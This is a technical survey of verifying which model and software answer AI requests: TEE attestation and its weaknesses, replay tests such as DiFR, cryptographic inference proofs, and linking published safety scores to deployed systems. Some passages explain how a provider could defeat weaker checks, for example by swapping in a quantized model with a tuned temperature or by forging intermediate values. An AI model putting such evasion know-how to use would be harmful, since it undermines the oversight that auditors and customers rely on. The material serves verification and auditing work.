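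These systems are small. Llama-3.1-405B has nearly 700 times as many weights as the model in Verity, and llama2.c is a tiny program compared with the inference servers that companies use to answer thousands of customers at once. Model size may be the lesser obstacle, since Bastion's proof doesn't depend on the values of the weights. The serving software, which is large and changes every few weeks, will probably be harder to verify. Still, formal verification recently became much less work with the help of AI, so it may be feasible for full-sized servers before long.

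### What a valid attestation leaves open

Until such proofs are common, the most important gap is that attestation does not show whether the attested code has flaws. A TEE "will faithfully execute whatever code it is given", as *AI Identity* (2026) puts it. The intrusion at NEAR AI exploited flaws in such code. According to Miller, the company had left an administrative function of SGLang without a password, and a second bug, in its own proxy, let an outsider reach it. Customers could have inspected the software containing both flaws, and teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had done so. Teemoon noted the missing password in its reviews from August onward but missed the two steps that the attacker used.

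Miller gives other reasons to doubt that public code gets enough scrutiny. He knows of only one professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI, Phala and Venice (another private inference service). He knows of no programme that pays people to report flaws in it. Four volunteer reviews of Venice's encryption, including his own, missed a flaw that would let an insider read the answers. So one app maker and a handful of volunteers had done most of the public checking.

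The hash may also leave something out. The security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's private inference service for WhatsApp and found that the hash did not cover some configuration data supplied by the host machine. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that someone who controlled the host could have tampered with this data and exposed users' messages while the attestation report remained valid. Meta fixed the problem, so such tampering now changes the hash.

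Customers also need to know who publishes the reference values. If the provider just lists the current hash on its website, it can replace the software and the hash together, and every check will still pass. Reproducible builds and public logs make the change detectable if someone rebuilds the software and reads the log.

Attesting one machine doesn't show that all requests go to attested machines. A provider could keep an attested server for auditors and send customers' requests elsewhere. To prevent this, the customer's own software must check the machine at each connection and send nothing if the check fails. Miller reports that the breached server at Phala was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and that the attacker also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. He thinks the TEE would have stopped the attack if it had been used properly. At NEAR AI, which sells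 confidential computing, the intruder also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that had never run inside a TEE.

Even a customer who checks every time may reach the wrong machine. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption for web traffic. They tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and with all seven a client could verify a legitimate server and still encrypt its data to a malicious one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) attributes the weakness to the protocol checking what software a server runs but not where the server is. Meta's WhatsApp service was among those affected. The encryption key in step 3 is therefore necessary but may not be sufficient, because security also depends heavily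 on the details of the protocol.

Attestation mostly describes how a machine started. If an intruder exploits a flaw in the running program, as happened at NEAR AI, the program behaves differently but its recorded hash stays the same. A fresh nonce doesn't help, because the chip will sign the old hash again. Attackers can also get in through management tools. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a flaw in its cloud service that let an attacker change some customers' confidential machines in June. The attacker added a script that may have read secrets after the machines restarted.

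Finally, every check relies on the chip maker, because the maker vouches for the signing keys and customers have no practical way to inspect the circuits. A leaked signing key would be especially hard to notice because, as Pogorelec points out, a valid signature looks the same whether the chip or a thief produced it.

Researchers with physical access to servers have repeatedly defeated such hardware, most recently Intel's and AMD's in September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Intel and AMD responded to earlier physical attacks by saying that their products are not meant to withstand physical tampering. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, argues that the technology is supposed to guard against exactly this threat.

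The makers' answer is reasonable if the customer is worried only about remote hackers or administrators who can't enter the server room, but not if the customer is worried about the provider itself, which owns the building. Phala (2025) told its customers that they remained protected against one physical attack because it requires direct access to a running server, but conceded that attestation alone doesn't prove where a workload runs. A customer who worries about physical attacks therefore also needs evidence about the data centre, such as an audit of who can enter it.

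### How close attested inference is to ordinary use

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, places attested inference among 20 mechanisms that a regulator could use to oversee AI systems while they are running. Six monitor what a service does, seven verify that the evidence about it is trustworthy, and seven enforce limits. Ansari rates each on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms | Example |
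|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 | Counting tokens for each request |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs integrating or scaling up, which should take two to three years | 2 | Attested inference |
| Requires R&D | Important parts are missing, and five to ten years of work remain | 2 | Mathematical proof that a model produced an answer |
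| Speculative | Only an academic idea | 1 | Energy monitoring for each request |

A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms. Five of the ratings matched exactly and two differed by one step, which is reassuring, though seven is a small sample.

The "near-term" rating reflects what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had documented by 22 May 2026. None offered attested inference through the ordinary interface to its models, although Google and Amazon rented out suitable machines. Ansari blames product decisions, since the technology itself was ready. A wider and later view is more encouraging:

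| Company | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Apple | Runs Private Cloud Compute for Apple Intelligence |
| Meta | Runs Private Processing for WhatsApp |
| Microsoft | Introduced Azure AI Confidential Inferencing in 2024 |
| Cohere | Offers an encrypted deployment that attests both processor and GPU |
| OpenAI | Announced in November that it is testing private inference |
| Anthropic | Published a design in June 2025; no documented service in May 2026 |
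| Google | Rents out confidential machines; no attested inference through Vertex AI in May 2026 |
| Amazon | Rents out isolated environments; no attested inference through Bedrock in May 2026 |

Smaller providers such as NEAR AI, Phala, Venice and Tinfoil advertise their use of TEEs, and Brave's AI assistant, Leo, now runs on NEAR AI's service. By Ansari's own definition, attested inference is arguably already "currently deployable", since Apple and Meta use the underlying technology at scale. But most customers who pay for the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google still can't get a signed report showing which software and model are answering them.

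Ansari also considers whom each mechanism would work against. He combines three levels of capability, from low to state-level, with four roles: the model's developer, the deployer who runs it, the user, and someone who retrains it. He rates attested inference adequate in two of the 12 resulting cases, partial in six and inadequate in one. It doesn't apply to the other three.

In the worst case, where the deployer has the resources of a state, Ansari rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms as inadequate and none as adequate. The three rated as partial are attested inference, signed records of an agent's tool calls, and limits on the rate of requests. Most of the 20 depend on the deployer's cooperation. Attestation depends on it less, but a state that runs its own data centres has full physical access to the hardware and may also be able to put pressure on a chip maker. A hospital choosing between commercial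 providers can reasonably give a valid attestation a lot of weight, but a government that wants to verify a rival's promise about its AI systems would need much more, such as inspectors in the building or hardware that both sides trust.

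## Can an answer be checked by re-running or proving the computation?

Attestation relies on a chip in the provider's own building, so a verifier who distrusts the provider may prefer to check the computation. If the verifier has the model's weights, it can replay a request on its own machine and compare the results. Replay takes little computation, but hardly anyone outside the provider can do it for a closed model. Without the weights, a verifier can instead ask the provider for a mathematical proof that a particular set of weights produced the answer. Making such a proof usually takes dozens of times as much computation as generating the answer.

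### Why honest runs differ

Replay is complicated because the same prompt doesn't always give exactly the same numbers. A model's arithmetic consists mostly of long sums, and computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. It adds 0.4 to 100 and gets 100, then adds another 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

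The order of the arithmetic depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests the server processes together). A prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers when the server is busy. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen3 model received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely token.

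### Scoring each token against a trusted run

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", tolerates these differences but measures them. It also deals with the deliberate randomness in how models choose tokens. Much serving software adds random noise to each candidate token's score and picks the highest total:

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

ℓ_i is the model's score for token i, g_i is the noise, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The software generates the noise from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same noise. A verifier who knows the seed can therefore predict nearly every token.

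The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's whole answer through a trusted copy of the model. This takes one pass and is several times faster than writing the answer token by token. At each position, the verifier works out which token t̂ it would have chosen and compares it with the provider's token t*:

δ = z(t̂) − z(t*)

Suppose the trusted copy's totals are 2.40 for "blue", 2.37 for "red" and −0.80 for "green". If the provider returned "blue", the score is 0. "Red" scores 0.03, which rounding could easily explain, while "green" scores 3.20, which rounding almost certainly couldn't. The verifier caps very large scores so that one extreme token doesn't outweigh the rest. It also uses the provider's own earlier tokens as context at each position, so one flipped token doesn't invalidate the later comparisons.

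More than 98% of tokens match exactly in honest runs, but often more than 95% still match when something small is wrong, so the verifier can tell very little from a single token. It therefore averages the scores over a batch of tokens and compares the average with those of honest batches from trusted machines.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. Each number measures how well the test separates altered batches from honest ones while wrongly flagging at most 1% of the honest ones. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

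| Deviation | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored intermediate results cut to 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The test missed the temperature change because honest runs of this model on different chips already varied by about as much. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change. A few thousand tokens are also enough to detect weights reduced to 8-bit precision, which statistical tests without a shared seed have had difficulty detecting.

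The shared seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler test measures only how likely the provider's tokens are, on average, under the trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by serving a 4-bit model and adjusting the temperature until the average matched the expected value. The same trick failed against DiFR, because the provider has to return particular tokens, and matching the average doesn't produce them.

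### Replaying live services

In November 2025, the researchers sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the noise and the need for a seed. Groq's answers were close to those of a full-precision copy and Silicon Flow's to those of an 8-bit copy, as each company advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation format with older built-in instructions, which probably explains much of the gap. As with the statistical tests, a failed replay doesn't by itself show fraud.

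A dishonest provider could also run the right model only when a customer sets the temperature to zero. To check ordinary traffic, the verifier needs the seed and the provider's exact sampling method. The researchers hadn't tested DiFR on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

A cooperating provider can send a short fingerprint of the model's intermediate results with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and didn't need a shared seed. But a fingerprint doesn't show that the model generated the text, because a provider could produce the text some other way, run it through the right model afterwards and send a correct fingerprint. This would save little money, since the provider would still have to run the expensive model, but it could matter to someone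 worried about manipulated answers.

### Replaying every bit

DiFR tolerates small differences, which a provider could use to send out secret messages or to process undeclared requests alongside the declared ones. This would worry a government checking a rival's promises about its AI work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that the tolerance is often unnecessary, because most of the apparent randomness follows fixed rules.

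Cankaya ran the same input ten times on each of seven Nvidia GPU products, and each product gave identical results every time. Results also matched between H100 and H200 chips, but not between A100 and H100 chips. The only truly random differences came from some software for compressed models that has many parts of the chip add to one total in whatever order they finish. This affected Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example.

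Otherwise, a verifier can reproduce the numbers exactly if the provider records five things:

- the chip model
- the exact weights, in the compressed form the server uses
- how the provider splits the model across chips
- the software versions, including any custom code
- the batch size at each step

The first four rarely change, and the last is usually one extra number per step. The provider doesn't have to slow its service down, whereas earlier software that made results independent of batch size reduced throughput by about 20%. Instead of storing all its intermediate results, the provider can keep a hash of one result from near the end of the computation. The verifier recomputes that hash and checks whether it matches.

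A verifier with the same type of chip can run the model again. For verifiers without one, Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of A100, L40, L40S and H100 chips on an ordinary processor. On the A100, it reproduced a complete pass through Qwen3-4B bit for bit, while the tests for the other three chips covered only individual parts of the model. One mismatch remained on the H100 with very short texts, where Nvidia's software used a proprietary routine. The program also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most leading models. Cankaya expects that supporting them will require no new types of arithmetic.

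Imitating a chip is slow, but a verifier needs to check only a small sample. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, would take about three server processors a day. Imitating the chip's rounding would multiply this by at least ten, to about 30 processors. The paper's most demanding case, with ten times as many requests and much longer texts, would take a few thousand. The estimates are based on operation counts, and nobody has yet measured a check on that scale.

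### How many answers to check

If a fraction f of a provider's answers is wrong and a verifier checks k answers chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of answers are wrong, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. If 0.1% are wrong, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. In general, it requires about 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of answers that are wrong. The total number of answers hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a provider with a billion answers as for one with a million.

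But the formula assumes that the provider can't tell which answers the verifier will pick, so the provider should commit to its records before the verifier chooses. A provider that cheats only one customer is also hard to catch with a sample of everyone's traffic. If that customer has 500 of a million answers and all of them are wrong, the verifier would need about 6,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. The customer could find one by checking any of its own answers.

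The formula also assumes that every check is correct. If a check catches a wrong answer only half the time, 300 checks at f = 1% give a 78% chance. False alarms are a bigger problem. If a test wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, a verifier who checks 300 answers from an honest provider also has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. DiFR avoids this by judging large batches. This works well when the provider has changed its whole service, but less well when it has changed only a few answers. Exact replay can judge each answer separately, because any mismatch means the record is wrong or the verifier's replay isn't faithful.

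Re-running an answer also requires a saved copy of the prompt. A customer can save and replay its own prompts, but an outside auditor who samples everyone's traffic needs access to other people's requests, which isn't possible under zero data retention (ZDR).

### Why checking can be cheaper than computing

Replay repeats the computation, while proofs rely on the fact that some computations are much easier to check than to do. The standard example is Rūsiņš Freivalds's 1977 check for matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a language model's computation.

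Suppose a provider claims that the product of two n × n matrices, A and B, is C. The verifier picks a random column of numbers, r, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

Multiplying an n × n matrix by a column takes n² multiplications, and the test uses three such products. Computing AB in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. For n = 4,096, the test takes about 50 million multiplications and the full product takes about 69 billion, nearly 1,400 times as many.

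The test can miss an error. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the provider claims 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 0), both sides give (19, 43), so the wrong answer passes. With r = (0, 1), the left side gives (22, 50) and the right side gives (22, 51), so the wrong answer fails.

If each entry of r is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a wrong product passes at most half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives the argument. Let D = AB − C be the error, with a non-zero entry in row j and column k. Fix every entry of r except the kth. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the jth entry of Dr by the non-zero entry of D, so the jth entry of Dr can be zero, as passing requires, for at most one of the two choices. A wrong product therefore passes twenty independent tests less than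 once in a million times. If the entries of r come from a larger set of numbers, one test can be enough. *Maverick* (2026) bounds the probability that a wrong product passes at 1/|F|, where |F| is the size of the number system.

The provider must fix C before it learns r, since otherwise it could choose an error that r doesn't reveal. *Maverick* points out that the check saves no computation when a matrix multiplies a single column, as happens when a model writes one token for one customer. It does save computation when the verifier checks many tokens together. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that the verifier also needs the matrices themselves, so a commitment to secret weights isn't enough. Freivalds' check therefore can't verify a closed model's computation on its own.

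### From one product to a whole model

Many modern proofs use a related method called sum-check, which lets a verifier check a huge sum without adding it up. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, explain how it works, and a tiny case shows the idea. Take

f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy

and suppose the provider claims that the values of f add up to 11 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The exchange goes as follows:

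1. The provider adds up over y only and sends the result, 7x + 2. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 2 and 9, which add up to 11.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say x = 5, where 7x + 2 is 37. The provider sends f(5, y) = 11 + 15y. The verifier checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 11 and 26, which add up to 37.
3. The verifier picks another random number, say y = 4, where 11 + 15y is 71. It computes f(5, 4) itself, gets 71 and accepts.

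If the true sum is 11 but the provider claims 12, it has to send a false formula in step 1, such as 8x + 2. This agrees with the true formula only at x = 0, so the two almost certainly give different values at a random x, and the provider has to send another false formula. The last value has to match f itself, and it almost certainly won't. Checking a sum of a million terms this way takes only 20 rounds.

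A method called GKR applies sum-check to a model layer by layer. It turns a claim about the output into a claim about the previous layer, and so on back to the input, which the verifier knows. The verifier also needs a few values calculated from the weights. The provider supplies these with evidence that they match its published commitment, so the verifier doesn't need the weights themselves.

A zero-knowledge proof also hides everything except whether the claim is true, which is useful to companies that want to prove which model answered without revealing the model itself. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues present such proofs as a way for a provider to show that it hasn't substituted a smaller model, while keeping the model's parameters private.

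### Proofs for large models

Until recently, these proofs were much too slow for large models. In tests reported in a 2026 paper on lighter proofs, zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to produce one proof for Llama-2-7B. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, on an ordinary 32-thread processor. In May 2026, Ansari still classed proofs that a model produced an answer as technology needing five to ten more years of work.

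Two systems released in November 2026 make that estimate look too cautious. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that its responses came from that model. Anthropic also suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a competing system and compares the two in detail.

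FlashProve works with a Llama 4 model that has about 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion, and it keeps the weights hidden. On one H100 chip, it processes about 111 tokens per second in batches, and each proof takes up about 19 megabytes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. By default, each proof checks only one token. According to Solberg, an optional mode checks every token in a stored reply by a looser rule, but neither mode checks random sampling, and a truncated reply still passes.

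Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including the random sampling and the decision to stop. On one high-end workstation GPU, Sable proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, which is 41 to 50 times as long as it takes to compute the tokens. Solberg estimates the cost at 6.4 cents. The proof is 135 megabytes, and an ordinary processor core can check it in 19 seconds. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so it suits auditors of open models.

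Both systems prove the computation of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because that makes the arithmetic exact. The provider has to serve this version, which differs slightly from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Many of the changed tokens may be near-ties, so the difference is probably smaller than that figure suggests. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Customers should still know that published benchmark results are for the original model.

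*FlashProve-Next* tries to avoid this by proving ordinary serving with its usual rounding. So far it has mostly done this at a small scale. A proof about a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time. Part of the argument that its proofs reveal nothing is unfinished.

A provider can prove a random sample of its answers instead of all of them. Suppose it commits to a million answers, and a customer's software then picks 300 at random for proof. Even if proving an answer cost 95 times as much as producing it, the proofs would add less than 3% to the provider's computing bill. If each proof covered the whole answer, the customer would have a 95% chance of catching a provider that had used the wrong model for 1% of its answers.

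### Lighter protocols and what they give up

Some protocols reduce computation by offering a weaker guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values in a computation. The verifier then picks a random path through the neural network, from the output back to the input. For each neuron on the path, the provider reveals its value, inputs and weights, and the verifier checks that the inputs and weights produce that value.

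On Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12 milliseconds. A zkLLM proof took 388 seconds on the same machine. The commitment-based proof is larger than zkLLM's, at 3.4 megabytes, and reveals some of the weights.

The main guarantee applies only to a provider that runs a substantially different model and submits that model's real intermediate values. A provider that forges the values might escape detection. The researchers tried several ways of forging them, in tests that included about 3.5 million path checks on Llama. None succeeded, but the researchers accept that better attacks may exist. If a forger can confine the inconsistency to one neuron in a layer of 4,096, a single random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding it. By the sampling formula, a 95% chance of finding it would take over 12,000 paths. At 3.4 megabytes each, these would come to about 42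 gigabytes, three times the size of the model's weights, although overlapping paths could share some data.

The guarantee may also not cover a provider that only reduces the model's precision, since an 8-bit copy behaves much like the original. The main Llama experiment compared the chat model with its base version, which is a bigger change than reducing precision.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe how to settle disputes between two providers when at least one is honest. The verifier repeatedly halves the part of the computation they disagree about until one small step remains, and checks only that step. A billion steps would take about 30 rounds. *Seal, Then Sample* uses sampling differently, proving the first and last parts of a model's computation and a random selection of the parts in between. An auditor can choose more parts to get more certainty, but this requires more proving.

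Liang and colleagues' GKR protocol makes proofs easier by changing the model. Their transformers mostly use additions and multiplications, while a separate network supplies values that are awkward to compute that way, such as those that keep numbers in a sensible range. The largest model they tested has 124 million weights, and proving its 12 blocks for eight tokens took 1,093 seconds. Proving a single block of a 32-million-weight version took 41 seconds.

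For that smaller model, checking a block took 0.21 seconds, more than twice the 0.09 seconds needed to recompute it, although the verifier doesn't have to store the weights. The protocol also relies on a separate worker for some of the checking, and assumes that the worker and the provider don't collude. The proof assumes the separate network's values are correct and leaves out the final steps that turn the model's numbers into words, so a valid proof doesn't yet show that the model produced the text a customer received.

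### What a pass shows

| Method | Who needs the full weights | Cost | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiFR | Provider and verifier | One fast pass over each sampled answer | A batch of answers is about as close to the trusted copy as honest runs are |
| Bit-exact replay | Provider and verifier | One pass on the same type of chip, or at least ten times as much work to imitate it | The recorded setup produces exactly the recorded numbers |
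| FlashProve | Provider only | 70 to 95 times ordinary inference | By default, the committed model would choose this one token next |
| Sable | Provider only | 41 to 50 times ordinary inference | The committed model produced this whole reply |
| Path sampling | Provider only, but the verifier sees some of them | Milliseconds for a 7-billion-weight model | The provider probably didn't run a very different model, unless it forged the values |
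| GKR with special transformers | Provider only | 1,093 seconds for eight tokens on a 124-million-weight model | The main part of the model ran correctly, given values that the proof doesn't check |

For an open model, replay is usually the better choice because it adds almost no overhead for the provider and works with the software providers already use. For a closed model, a customer who won't rely on attestation needs a proof that hides the weights, and FlashProve is the closest to practical. An auditor with access to the weights could replay a closed model's answers, but customers would then have to trust the auditor.

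None of these methods shows that an answer is right or safe. If the law firm's model gives the wrong meaning for a clause in the contract, an exact replay reproduces the error, and a proof confirms that the error came from the committed weights. The provider could also prove that it processed the contract correctly and still store a copy.

Like an attested hash, the commitment needs a trustworthy link to a named model. For an open model, anyone can compute the commitment from the published weights and compare it with the provider's. For a closed model, customers can tell whether the provider used the same weights as last week, but not whether those are the weights the provider tested for safety.

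## How can a published test result be tied to the system people use?

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's safety test results. Those results apply to one set of weights with particular settings. The service customers use may have newer weights, different hidden instructions, different filters, or a router that sends some requests to another model. Attestation can show which weights a server loaded, and a proof can show which weights produced an answer, but neither shows that the company's testers used the same weights.

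In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether nine companies that sell access to their own models link published safety results to the versions customers use. Seven published numerical safety results, and all nine gave their models dated or otherwise versioned names. Only Anthropic identified the exact version it had tested by a name customers could use to request it, but some of its dangerous-capability scores were the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. No company gave outsiders a way to trace an answer back to the version in the safety report. One researcher scored the companies, and a co-author then checked the evidence for the scores.

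OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a dated version, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't specify which dated version the testers used. If an auditor measured a lower refusal rate than the card reports, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the card was wrong or the model had changed.

A name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in 19 months. The host matters too. For example, Microsoft's Azure service by default applies to OpenAI's models a content filter that OpenAI's own service doesn't have.

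More precise version names would help. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can return to the version it tested. But Replicate assigns the hash itself, and without attestation customers have to trust the company to load the matching files.

### The links that must hold

A published score describes the answers a customer gets only if five things are true:

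1. The weights in the test are the weights that answer customers.
2. The configuration is the same, including hidden instructions, filters, tools and sampling settings.
3. The testers ran the test that the report names, with all of its questions.
4. Nobody altered the score afterwards.
5. The provider hasn't changed the system since the test.

If a company only signed its system card, readers would know that nobody had altered the score since, but not whether the score came from the system they use. As a stronger approach, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that states wanting to check each other's models run the same code and weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) during both testing and deployment.

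### Running the test inside protected hardware

An early version of this idea came from Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*. They wanted to make model cards, the short documents that describe a model's properties, checkable by machine. A program inside a TEE loads the model and the test set, hashes both and calculates the score. The chip then signs all three together:

Sign(h(model), h(test set), score)

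When the model later answers a customer, a TEE signs a second statement:

Sign(h(model), h(input), h(output))

If both statements contain the same model hash, the model that gave the answer is the one that received the score. The test-set hash doesn't show what the test contains or whether it is a good test, so a trusted outside body has to vouch for it.

Duddu and colleagues tried this on an Intel processor with six small models of 12,000 to 14.7 million weights. The models predicted incomes from census records, judged ages from photographs and classified film reviews. Attesting a score added at most 0.35% to the time the test took. Attesting a single answer added between 40% and 3,955% to the time taken to produce it, because the chip took 23 to 32 milliseconds to sign and the smallest model ran in under one. The overhead falls to between 17% and 117% if the chip attests an ordinary software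 key once and that key signs the answers.

A signature would add only a few milliseconds to the seconds a large language model takes to write an answer, but hashing hundreds of gigabytes of weights for every answer would add a long delay. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) avoids this delay by hashing the weights once at startup and reusing the result. Its signed statement for each answer also includes one part of the configuration, the system prompt, which contains the provider's instructions to the model.

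Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, extended the approach to a language model, with a provider and an auditor who don't trust each other. Their protocol has three steps:

1. **Preparation.** If the full model is too big for the TEE that will run the test, another TEE makes a smaller copy by reducing the precision of the weights. It signs the hashes of the original and the copy together.
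2. **Audit.** The provider sends its encrypted model to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends its encrypted test code and questions. Neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test, publishes the score and a signed statement in a public log, and shuts down.
3. **Use.** Another TEE fetches the signed statements from the log and loads the provider's model. It stops if the model's hash doesn't match. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

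The paper's text says the audit statement covers the score as well as the hashes, but the pseudocode signs only the hashes. Anyone who builds the system should follow the text, because someone could replace an unsigned score.

Schnabl and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave had no GPU and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for a GPU without an enclave. The attested test was about 48 times as expensive, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens compared with $0.12 on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares an ordinary processor with the GPU and leaves out the enclave. The researchers expected the overhead to fall to about five times with a GPU that supports confidential computing, but noted that such hardware couldn't yet protect several GPUs working together. *Benchmarking Confidential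 Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems that remove this limit by also encrypting the links between GPUs.

The preparation step weakens the chain because it lets a provider test the reduced copy and serve the full model, on the assumption that the two behave alike. In the experiment, the 4-bit model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the 16-bit model 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. Both gave toxic answers at nearly the same rate, 12 and 13 times in 500. The signed link between the two hashes shows that one model came from the other, but whether they behave alike has to be tested.

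### A secret model and a secret test

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report the strongest demonstration so far in *Double Blind Evals*. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret, on a confidential H100 GPU in Google's cloud. The test prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, handled the encryption and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model with its own private prompts. A 2024 pilot by some of the same people had used only GPT-2 and five questions.

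The evidence still depended heavily on Google. Its engineers couldn't replace all the proprietary code in time, so AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect everything that ran. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the exact operating system image, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. The pilot did much more to keep the prompts secret than to connect the result to the live service. The paper gives no score, and it describes no way for customers of the public Gemini service to check that they are using the tested weights.

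Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles than computing time. This is encouraging because a provider and an auditor could reuse much of the legal and review work for the next test.

### Attaching a proof to the score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no trusted hardware. The provider publishes a hash of its model's weights and runs the model on every question in the test. For each answer, it makes a zero-knowledge proof that the answer came from weights with that hash. It can publish the proofs together so that anyone can recalculate the score, or it can keep the individual answers private and make one more proof that the score is correct.

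A customer can later challenge any answer from the live service, and the provider must then prove that the answer came from weights with the same hash. Because the proof comes afterwards, it doesn't delay the answer. If customers choose their challenges at random, a provider that often substitutes another model will probably fail one.

In 2024 this kind of proof worked only for tiny models. One proof for a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 weights took 2,781 seconds and needed a 219-gigabyte key file. Each token a language model generates needs its own proof, so even a test with 500 one-token answers would have taken 16 days on one machine.

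Later systems are much faster. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a provable version of DeepSeek-V3, a full-sized language model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof designed specifically for audits. The provider commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test, so the provider can't adjust the model to suit the questions. Proving one 512-token sequence would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. At that rate, proving 500 sequences on the 13-billion-weight model would take about 18 hours.

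Those times are sums of separate benchmarks on synthetic data, since the researchers didn't prove a complete test. Their standard score measures the probability the model assigns to a given text, not what the model would write. A model might assign a fairly high probability to a refusal and still help with a harmful request. The provider also sees the questions once the test begins, so the auditor needs new ones for the next version.

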